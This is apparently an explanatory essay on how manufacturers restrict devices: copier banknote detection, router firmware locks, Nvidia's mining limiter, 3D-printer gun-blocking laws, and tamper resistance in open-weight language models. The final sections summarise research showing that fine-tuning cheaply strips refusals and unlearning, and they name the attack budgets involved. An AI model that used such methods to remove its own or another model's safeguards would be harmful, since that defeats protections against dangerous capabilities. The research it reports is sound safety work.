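A manufacturer might leave the computer open except for a small enclave that the owner couldn't read or change. The owner could still install any operating system and any program. This is the most promising compromise between restricting a computer and keeping it general-purpose. Intel offered such an enclave in consumer PCs, and for some years a PC needed it to play the highest-resolution Blu-ray discs with licensed software.

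An enclave can restrict the use of a secret that reaches the computer only in encrypted form. A film company might require attestation from the enclave and then send it a key that allows three viewings. The enclave decrypts the film and sends it to the screen through an encrypted cable, while the open operating system handles only encrypted data. Unless the owner defeats the hardware's protections, he can't save the film digitally or watch it a fourth time, and his other programs run as before.

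Even with this limited rule, the owner could use up his three viewings and then restore an old file that records three remaining, because the open operating system stores the enclave's files. Sony's customers could do the same with XCP. The count therefore has to be kept in protected storage or on the company's server. The owner can also cut the power, withhold messages or point a camera at the screen.

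An enclave can't restrict anything that the owner can do without it. If he has an unencrypted copy of the film, he can play it with an ordinary program. If the enclave contains a text filter, the filter checks only the text that his programs send to it, and he can write a program that sends none. To force him to use the filter, the manufacturer would have to route the screen, disk and network through the enclave. The enclave would then be the bottom layer of a locked computer, which would still have the problem of encoded text.

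The filter can stop the owner only if the enclave holds something the owner needs for the forbidden output and can't get elsewhere, such as a film's decryption key or perhaps a language model's weights. The restriction lasts only until somebody extracts that secret or gets it from another source. After Intel dropped its enclave technology from consumer processors, new PCs had no licensed way to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, but they could still play films that somebody had already decrypted.

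## Restrictions built into printers, radios and graphics cards

A computer by itself produces only data. To turn a file into a banknote, a radio signal or a gun part, the owner needs another device. A manufacturer could restrict that device and leave the computer open. The owner could still make, copy and edit the forbidden file, but the restricted device wouldn't print or transmit it.

Most of these devices contain a small computer that runs firmware (software the manufacturer installs). An owner who can replace the firmware can remove the restriction, so the manufacturer still has to lock the device. But a locked printer doesn't affect the programs on the owner's PC, so the owner loses much less than with a locked PC.

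Manufacturers have built restrictions into colour copiers, Wi-Fi routers and graphics cards. In 2026, New York and California passed laws that may extend these restrictions to 3D printers.

### Banknotes

Since about 1996, many countries have printed a pattern of five small rings on their banknotes so that colour copiers can recognise money. Central banks have never officially mentioned the pattern. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn discovered it on the ten-euro note in early 2002, while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation because it resembles Orion.

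Copier makers have not published their method, but a pattern like this is easy to detect. There are ten distances between five rings. Rotating the note leaves these distances unchanged, and enlarging it scales them all equally, so their ratios stay the same. A program can look for small rings and compare these ratios with the expected ones. Few other documents have five rings in this arrangement, so the copier rarely blocks one by mistake.

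Home computers and scanners gave counterfeiters another method. The central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a defence in May 2000, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which the banks set up for the purpose. Currency News explains that the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System relies on a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc, which note designers embed in the artwork. Software can detect the watermark, but people don't normally notice it. If someone tries to reproduce a protected note, the software stops the process and alerts the user.

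The check runs inside copying equipment and image editors. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks gave the code to the industry for free, and that it first appeared in Adobe's Photoshop CS, where it blocked users from opening images of currency. Manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, without being told how it worked.

An owner can avoid the check by using an image editor that doesn't have it, such as GIMP, a free program whose source code anyone can change. Banknotes without the marks are also unprotected. The United States first put the rings on a new twenty-dollar note in 2003, and older notes are still legal tender. The system therefore targets casual owners who have an ordinary scanner and won't look for other software, rather than professional counterfeiters, who have printing presses and never depended on copiers.

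There is little evidence of how much counterfeiting the counterfeit deterrence system has prevented. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group points out that levels of counterfeit currency remain low, but holograms, special paper and long prison sentences could also explain that. The US Secret Service said in 2014 that inkjet and laser printers had produced almost 60 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered in the country the year before, compared with less than 1 per cent in the 1990s. So the system didn't stop people from printing money at home. But printers became much better and cheaper over the same period, and the share might have risen further without the system.

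Lawful users seem to lose little. Banknote News' *Scan modern notes without CDS problems* describes a growing number of collectors who had trouble scanning modern notes, and some graphic designers complained that Photoshop blocked lawful uses of currency images. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* maintains that the system does not track users or noticeably slow their equipment.

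Many colour laser printers help the authorities trace users by covering each page with tiny yellow dots that encode the date, the time and the identity of the printer. Xerox and Canon developed the method in the mid-1980s, and the public learned of it in 2004, when Dutch authorities used the dots in a counterfeiting investigation. The dots leave the owner free to print anything, but they appear on anonymous letters and political leaflets as well as on forged money.

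### Wi-Fi routers

A Wi-Fi router is a small computer with a radio attached. Some owners replace its firmware with OpenWrt or DD-WRT, free systems that add functions and can provide security fixes after the manufacturer stops issuing them. The new firmware may also let the owner change the radio's frequency and power.

Wi-Fi routers that use the 5-gigahertz band can interfere with the weather radars that detect dangerous winds near airports. A router may use the radars' frequencies only if it listens for their pulses and changes channel when it detects one. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) traced interference at several airports to outdoor wireless equipment, some of which the operators had altered or set up wrongly. In 2014, the FCC ordered manufacturers of 5-gigahertz Wi-Fi equipment to prevent anyone from reprogramming it to transmit outside its approved limits.

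Limits on a radio's frequency and power are simple to check. The rule "transmit only between 5.725 and 5.85 gigahertz, at no more than 1 watt" is a safety property that depends on two numbers. A small component could check both numbers before each transmission without examining the data, so re-encoding the data would not help the owner break the rule.

In guidance from March 2015, the FCC asked manufacturers to explain how they protected a device against third-party firmware "such as DD-WRT". The cheapest way to comply was to make the router accept only firmware that the manufacturer had signed. This also locked the firewall, the network settings and everything else on the router, although the FCC's rule concerned only the radio.

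A proposal that summer to apply similar rules to other radio equipment drew thousands of objections. About 260 engineers and researchers, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, warned that locked routers would remain insecure when manufacturers failed to fix them. In November the FCC said it had not meant to ban open firmware, and removed the reference to DD-WRT from its guidance. The rule itself remained, and in early 2016 the Chinese manufacturer TP-Link began locking the routers it sold in the United States.

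Linksys, another manufacturer, stored the radio limits for its WRT routers separately from the main firmware and protected only those limits. Owners could still install OpenWrt, but it could not raise the radio's power above the permitted level.

In August 2016, TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement with the FCC because some of its routers had let American users choose another country's settings and so exceed US power limits on certain channels. The same settlement required TP-Link to keep the rest of the router open by working with open-source developers and chip makers so that owners could install third-party firmware.

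Interference did not stop. In 2020 the FCC proposed fines against several wireless internet providers in Puerto Rico for disturbing the weather radar at San Juan. These businesses had outdoor transmitters, which inspectors could find by following the signal. Because radio transmissions can be traced this way, the authorities don't have to rely entirely on the lock in the device.

### Graphics cards and Ethereum

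A graphics card does many simple calculations at once, mainly to draw pictures for games. In early 2021 people were also buying the cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers could hardly find any. Miners earned Ethereum by trying one number after another in a fixed calculation until one gave a result below a certain limit, so a faster card earned them more money.

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half the normal speed, without slowing games. Nvidia did not publish the signs the card looked for, but Ethereum mining was distinctive because it made the card repeatedly read small pieces of a data set of more than 4 gigabytes in an unpredictable order. The limiter therefore looked for a type of work instead of a mark someone had added.

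Nvidia was well placed to enforce this limit because it designed the chip, signed the card's firmware and wrote the driver, the program through which Windows uses the card. The company said these three authenticated one another, so an owner could not remove the limiter by altering just one of them.

Less than a month later, in March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver containing internal development code that switched off the limiter on some computers. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Because the copies carried Nvidia's valid signature, owners of the first RTX 3060 cards could keep using them. In May, Nvidia began selling new versions of the RTX 3060 and several faster cards with a revised limiter that the withdrawn driver did not affect.

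In August 2021, a mining program called NBMiner restored the limited cards to about 70 per cent of full speed. Other programs let a card mine Ethereum and a second currency at the same time, which used the capacity that the limiter left idle. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored most of the limited cards to full speed. Developers of mining programs commonly kept a percentage of what their users earned, so they had a financial reason to find and distribute such methods.

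The limiter eventually failed, but it was of some benefit to Nvidia's other customers for a while. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about 19 months after the limiter was introduced in February 2021, and miners had full speed on most limited cards for only the last four of those months. As with copy protection for games, a delay can cover most of the period that matters. It is much harder to tell whether more cards reached gamers as a result, since cards stayed scarce and sold well above their list prices throughout 2021. A card that mines at half speed may still be profitable if the currency is valuable enough.

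The limiter had little effect on people who didn't mine cryptocurrency, but it shows how a manufacturer can use such a restriction commercially. Nvidia introduced it alongside a separate range of cards for professional miners.

### How a 3D printer could check for gun parts

Most "3D-printed guns" are only partly printed. The maker usually prints the frame or receiver, which normally carries the serial number, and buys the other parts. Police call a gun without a serial number a ghost gun because they cannot trace it through sales records.

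The owner of a 3D printer starts with a design file, commonly in the STL format, which describes the surface of an object as many small triangles. A program called a slicer divides the object into horizontal layers and lists the movements needed to print each one. The laws call this list geometric code. The printer's firmware reads it, moves the nozzle and pushes out plastic.

Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) set out three places for a check:

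- The printer's firmware could examine each job as it arrives.
- The printer could accept jobs from only one slicer, which would examine each design first.
- The printer could accept jobs from several approved slicers, if each proved its identity with a digital watermark or something similar.

A check in the printer's firmware is the hardest to bypass, but the firmware receives only movement commands and would have to reconstruct the object from them. The printer's processor may be far too slow for that. A slicer has the whole design and a PC's processing power, but the owner controls the PC and could try to extract whatever secret the slicer uses to identify itself, as programmers extracted the key from a DVD player. With either slicer design, the printer also has to refuse jobs from all other slicers, including harmless ones the owner wrote.

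A program could check each design by comparing it with a library of known gun parts. An exact comparison would miss a part if someone had moved a single triangle in its file. A geometric search compares properties of the shape, such as its dimensions and the arrangement of its holes, so it can match designs that are similar but not identical. Lieb reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026) that an employee of Physna, a company that develops this technology, called it mature and ready for the purpose.

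### The laws in New York, California and Washington

New York's law, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, forbids the sale or delivery of 3D printers that lack "blocking technology". New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as hardware, software or firmware that blocks every job unless a detection algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law's definition of a printer also includes machines that cut a shape out of solid material, such as computer-controlled mills.

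The law allows the state to build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer manufacturers and qualified software developers may use the library to improve their detectors, and the state must guard it against misuse. This precaution is necessary because a complete library of printable gun parts would help the people the law is meant to stop.

A working group must meet within 90 days and make recommendations within another year. The state then has nine months to write the rules, and the ban on sales begins a year after that. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the ban will start around the middle of 2029. But if the working group concludes that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

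According to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the only exempt buyers are those with a state gunsmith licence, a federal firearms licence and written permission from the attorney general. Schools, hospitals and factories have no exemption. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* mentions a penalty of $5,000 per product, but the statute applies it only to members of the gun industry. The attorney general can ask a court to stop any other seller, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

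California began with a stricter bill, AB 2047. The June version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses, would have banned printers without blocking technology from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state would have set acceptable rates for missed gun parts and false alarms, but could not have required a detector that never missed anything. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the technology with intent to make guns.

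Legislators removed most of this in August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) makes both the technical requirements and the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards. By July 2027, California's Department of Justice must begin checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. The ban on sales starts a year later. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

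A standard published in July 2027 could thus lead to a ban in July 2030 if the department used all its time, and one published just before the deadline could lead to a ban in 2032. As of August 2026, ASTM had no such standard, according to *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), by the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo. Fabbaloo also noted that legislators had dropped an earlier exemption for industrial printers. The signed law exempts only machines that the entertainment industry uses exclusively for props, though the department may add others.

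Washington's House Bill 2321 was the most demanding of the three. It would have applied from July 2027 and required blocking that "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. None of the console makers in the previous section could have guaranteed that at the time of sale. The bill died in committee (Fabbaloo, *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, 2026). The state instead passed House Bill 2320, which was signed on 24 March 2026 (Washington Governor's Office, *Bill actions*). It prohibits people from using 3D printers and computer-controlled mills to make certain guns and restricts the digital files, but does not require any change to the machines.

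### The case for blocking

Supporters argue that existing bans act too late, after somebody has made the gun. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the California bill, told the state's legislators about a series of recent police cases, including the arrest of a San Jose teenager who had two printers in his bedroom and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. According to an Everytown report that the bill's author cited, recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

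Lieb reports that the number of privately made guns that police nationwide recovered and submitted to federal authorities grew from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The government did not say how many had printed parts, and many ghost guns come from kits.

In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg compared the New York law to printers that will not print US currency. He hoped other states would follow and manufacturers would then adopt the technology nationwide.

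The most convincing argument for blocking gun prints is that inconvenience deters people. Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easy choice, and that supporters are betting that a refused print will discourage most would-be gun makers. This argument applies to casual printer owners, such as a sixteen-year-old who downloads a popular design, gets an error message and may well give up, even if an engineer would not.

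### Schneier's comparison and the makers' objections

In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) wrote that he understood the policy goals but that "the solution just won't work". He considered it the same problem as DRM, because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things, and referred readers to Doctorow.

The comparison is right about control, because the printer's firmware and the slicer run on machines the owner holds, and one expert can publish replacement firmware for everyone with the same model. It is weaker about copies. Once one person breaks the protection on a film, everyone else can download the film without any tool. A gun part is a physical object, so each person who wants to make one still has to install the replacement firmware or find an unrestricted printer, and supporters want that extra effort to be required.

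It may not be a large step. Many hobby printers run open-source firmware, and their owners expect to modify it. People also build printers from parts, which include motors, a heated nozzle and a small control board. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that there were over 3 million printers in the world. New York's ban applies to selling and delivering printers, so people who already own one can keep using it. Decker's association supports the legislation in both states, but Decker said that "it's not going to work" and called it a political statement.

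Owners can also change the design. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) describes a hypothetical model of an elephant with a gun component attached to its side. The owner would print the whole model and cut off the elephant, which would defeat a detector that compared only complete objects. A better detector could search for known parts inside larger objects, and the June version of the California bill mentioned such searches. But the more loosely a detector matches shapes, the more harmless objects it will block. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave Lieb the examples of ordinary pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger, which might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun.

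Gun parts are hard to detect because they are defined by what they do. A tube may be a gun barrel or a piece of plumbing, depending on the material, the other parts and the person who assembles them, and the printer has no information about any of these. Stevenson (2026) concludes in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that reliable detection can never work, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the California law is effectively dead. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the law doesn't require perfection and ASTM could write a standard that requires only a certain success rate on a set of known files. Such a standard may or may not be worth its cost.

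Fabbaloo expects that small manufacturers could not afford to develop a detector and would have to pay for an outside service. If the check ran on that service's computers, each printer would need an internet connection and would upload the owner's designs, including confidential ones. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* relays the concerns of Adafruit, an electronics company, about schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses.

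### A million print jobs

Even an accurate detector may be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if very few jobs are forbidden. Suppose owners send a million jobs to their printers, and 100 of these are gun parts. The detector catches 95 per cent of the gun parts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published reliable error rates for detectors in ordinary use.

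| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged jobs, 95 (less than 1 per cent) are gun parts. The printer refuses about 105 harmless objects for each gun part it stops. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each flagged job would need about 840 hours.

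Catching all 100 gun parts would hardly change the proportion of correct flags, because harmless objects cause nearly all the flags. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless objects. The proportion also depends on how common gun parts are. If 10,000 of the million jobs were gun parts, the original detector would catch 9,500 of them and flag 9,900 harmless objects, so almost half of its flags would be correct.

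The 95 per cent figure overstates how well the check would stop an owner who keeps trying. If each altered version of a design has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 14 versions gets through is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 per cent. Refused attempts use no plastic, because the check comes before printing. Neither the New York law nor the California law requires printers to report refused jobs, so the owner can experiment unobserved. Mandatory reporting would change that, but with the numbers above, the police would also receive about 10,000 reports of harmless objects.

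### What made a restriction hold

The banknote system has lasted for more than twenty years largely because central banks design the notes that the software has to detect. They can put a mark in the artwork of every new note, and a forger has to reproduce that artwork to make a convincing copy. People who publish gun designs have no reason to mark them. And because a printed gun part only has to work, its designer can change any feature that doesn't affect its function.

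A radio limit needs no mark because it applies to frequency and power, which a small component can measure directly. Linksys could therefore protect the limit and leave the rest of the router open. Of these devices, the router comes closest to having a restriction without a locked computer. This approach doesn't work for gun parts, because 3D printers make guns and toys with the same temperatures, speeds and movements.

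Incentives explain much of the difference between the banknote checks and Nvidia's limiter. Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, so it had more power over its cards than the central banks had over copiers. But its limiter reduced the income of thousands of people who owned suitable equipment, and developers could earn money by removing it. Hardly anyone needs to photocopy banknotes for a lawful purpose, and those who do can use another program. If a check on 3D printers often refused harmless jobs or blocked open firmware, it would likewise give many law-abiding hobbyists a reason to bypass it. They would publish their methods, and people who wanted guns could use them too.

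A 3D-printer rule that covered only close matches to the most popular gun files might stop some teenagers, though determined owners would get round it. Such a narrow rule would make few mistakes and give hobbyists less reason to attack it. Before imposing the rule on everybody, New York and California could measure how often a detector blocks ordinary designs and how long people without special skills take to get a known gun part past it.

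Restricting a device works only if the owner needs it to produce the output. Someone who wants text from a local language model can read it on any screen, without a copier, radio or printer.

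## Training a downloadable language model to lack a capability

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can leave out the developer's filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., March 2026), a survey of the field, calls such filters trivial to disable. Any lasting restriction therefore has to be in the weights.

The owner can change the weights too, but they are billions of numbers, and no labelled part of the file holds the forbidden subject. The usual way to change them is fine-tuning, in which a program runs batches of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable.

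Unlike a locked platform, a restriction in the weights leaves the rest of the computer alone, and the owner can still run any other model. But nothing prevents the owner from modifying the weights for as long as he likes. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to increase the amount of fine-tuning required. They measure their success as tamper resistance, which researchers usually count in training steps or tokens.

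### Declining and not knowing

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. In a much shorter second stage, developers train it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Here, "knowing" something means only that the model can produce the information without anyone supplying it.

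Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to reveal the plot of a certain novel. The developer could train the finished model to reply that it can't discuss the book, or remove the novel and everything written about it from the pretraining text. Neither model will describe the plot when asked, but the first still has the plot in its weights, while the second would have to be taught it. People who download a model can undo refusal training with little compute, and thousands of models have already been published without their original safeguards.

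Unlearning is a third method, in which researchers retrain a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. The retrained model often appears ignorant of the subject in ordinary tests. But according to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps of fine-tuning. That is far too few to teach a subject from scratch, so the retraining had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. Researchers therefore can't establish that a model lacks a subject just by asking it questions. They have to try to teach it the subject and measure how quickly it learns.

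### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a safeguard last by including the attack in the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a finished model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats this cycle, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the restricted subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
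2. Measure how well the copy now predicts text on that subject.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any change in how the original handles ordinary text.

If θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

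L₁ is low when the attacked copy is useless on the restricted subject, and L₂ is low when the original still works normally on everything else. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biosecurity, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the weights after 64 steps of attack is impractical. TAR therefore treats the attack's change to the weights as a fixed amount added to the original.

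The choice of L₁ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier approach, which made the attacked copy's errors as large as possible, the copy made huge errors during the first few steps of the attack and then recovered. Rewarding predictions that spread probability evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps.

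The test used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Other subjects | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
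| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Most of the 26 attacks left TAR's score near 25 per cent, but six raised it above 50, and the most successful raised it to 68, almost the score of the undefended model. An owner needs only one method that works, so the highest score matters more than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR did less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not simulated, and they expected later work to fix this weakness.

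The defence also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across separate versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR helped less when used to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

### What independent testers found

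Developers often report that these defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. The results differ partly because each team chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test of resistance to tampering, *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its general ability, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request without giving useful answers.

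Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the worst score of the same model without a defence. But even before anyone attacked it, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

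Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. No defence withstood the full-strength attacks. Some did well against a weakened attack after the researchers tuned them for it. For example, Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such tuning is of limited use on a home computer, because the owner decides how strong the attack will be.

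Safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning can also fail under cheaper kinds of tampering that involve no training, according to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

These poor results are for models that know a subject but decline to discuss it. TamperBench did not test models that had never learned the subject.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study first released in 2025, removed text about biological threats before pretraining. Their filter had two stages:

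1. A simple program searched each document for terms on a list. About 92 per cent of the documents had too few of these terms to need further checks, and the filter kept them.
2. A small classifier judged the rest and removed those it rated as too closely related to the subject.

The first stage, a word list, would pass an essay on Albert Camus but might send a public-health leaflet about coughs and pathogens to the classifier, which should keep it. The classifier added about 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total, including many harmless ones.

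The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

To measure tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* puts the material at up to 25,000 papers. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either,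 but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative defence that scrambles a finished model's internal calculations when the subject comes up.

The study makes more cautious claims than the Oxford announcement, which quotes one of the researchers as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". Three hundred million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the pretraining text, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

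O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material could be the main obstacle to retraining. The harmless questions and papers they used had cost another team over $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous material should be harder to get. The argument is reasonable for an owner working alone, but whoever retrains the model can publish the new weights for others to use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight model developer Z.AI, makes the same point but still ranks filtering among the most durable defences available.

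In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue from short experiments on the same filtered models that much of the measured resistance may be an artefact of how the weights are expressed. If so, a regulator could not rely on the number of steps a model withstood in one study as a minimum.

### Why half the data was not enough

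OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company filtered hazardous content out of the pretraining text and cut several biology data sets to about half their usual share. It had not cut those data sets for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. To compare the models' biology knowledge, the researchers removed the refusals from both. The two did about equally well, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

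This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove a subject completely. Discarding half of a hundred documents that state a fact still leaves fifty. Wallace and colleagues also inferred, more hopefully, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on additional biology text. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but is sensitive to how developers carry it out. Precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much text they removed.

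A model can also learn from fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on English documents, but the model learned some basic French because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such a fragment or discard everything around it as well.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, a model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

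Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know a subject to recognise and decline questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to decline medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a developer can filter a subject out of the training data and still train the model to refuse questions about it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use the discarded documents. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, their program takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making that text less probable. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to match the unfiltered model's performance on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

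That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 novels, or 0.01 per cent of what the model had processed in pretraining. It is far below the 300 million tokens in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, probably because the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas that study tested knowledge of specific facts.

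Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Later training on those genomes can improve some of the abilities the developers meant to withhold.

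*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that developers can use the same filtering methods to remove a historical event or a political viewpoint. The owner can't easily detect such a removal, whereas a user who gets a refusal at least learns that somebody has restricted the subject.

### Modules that can be deleted

A model trained on filtered text is less useful to a vaccine researcher, who may need the missing virology. A developer could train several models on differently filtered text, but each would require a full training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method that avoids these repeated runs, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It trains one model and collects knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part that the developer can delete.

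A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. The output of this part of the layer is

output = E₁(h) + m₂ × E₂(h) + m₃ × E₃(h) + …

Here h is the input, E₁ is the main block, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is present and 0 if it isn't.

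The modules specialise because the training program treats different texts differently:

- On general text, the main block makes the predictions and learns from the errors. Sometimes a randomly chosen module takes part as well, so that the main block works with or without it.
- On virology text, the main block and the virology module make the predictions together. The module learns from every batch, but the rest of the model learns from only some of them (about half, in the main experiment).

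Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the virology module. Deleting that module removes most of the knowledge and leaves the rest of the model working.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run produced a general version and a version for each subject. These five versions closely matched five models that the team had trained separately on filtered text.

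A model scores 0.6 on a kind of text if it predicts that text as well as an unfiltered model did 60 per cent of the way through training. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models scored 0.65. Neither method brought the score near zero, because a story on an unfamiliar topic still uses familiar language.

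When half the training text had no subject labels, GRAM removed much more knowledge of the targeted subjects than ordinary filtering did. The score on those subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter that relies on labels lets unlabelled virology papers through as general text, and the whole model learns from them. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text. The researchers think the virology module, which has already specialised, then absorbs most of what those papers teach, but they haven't confirmed this.

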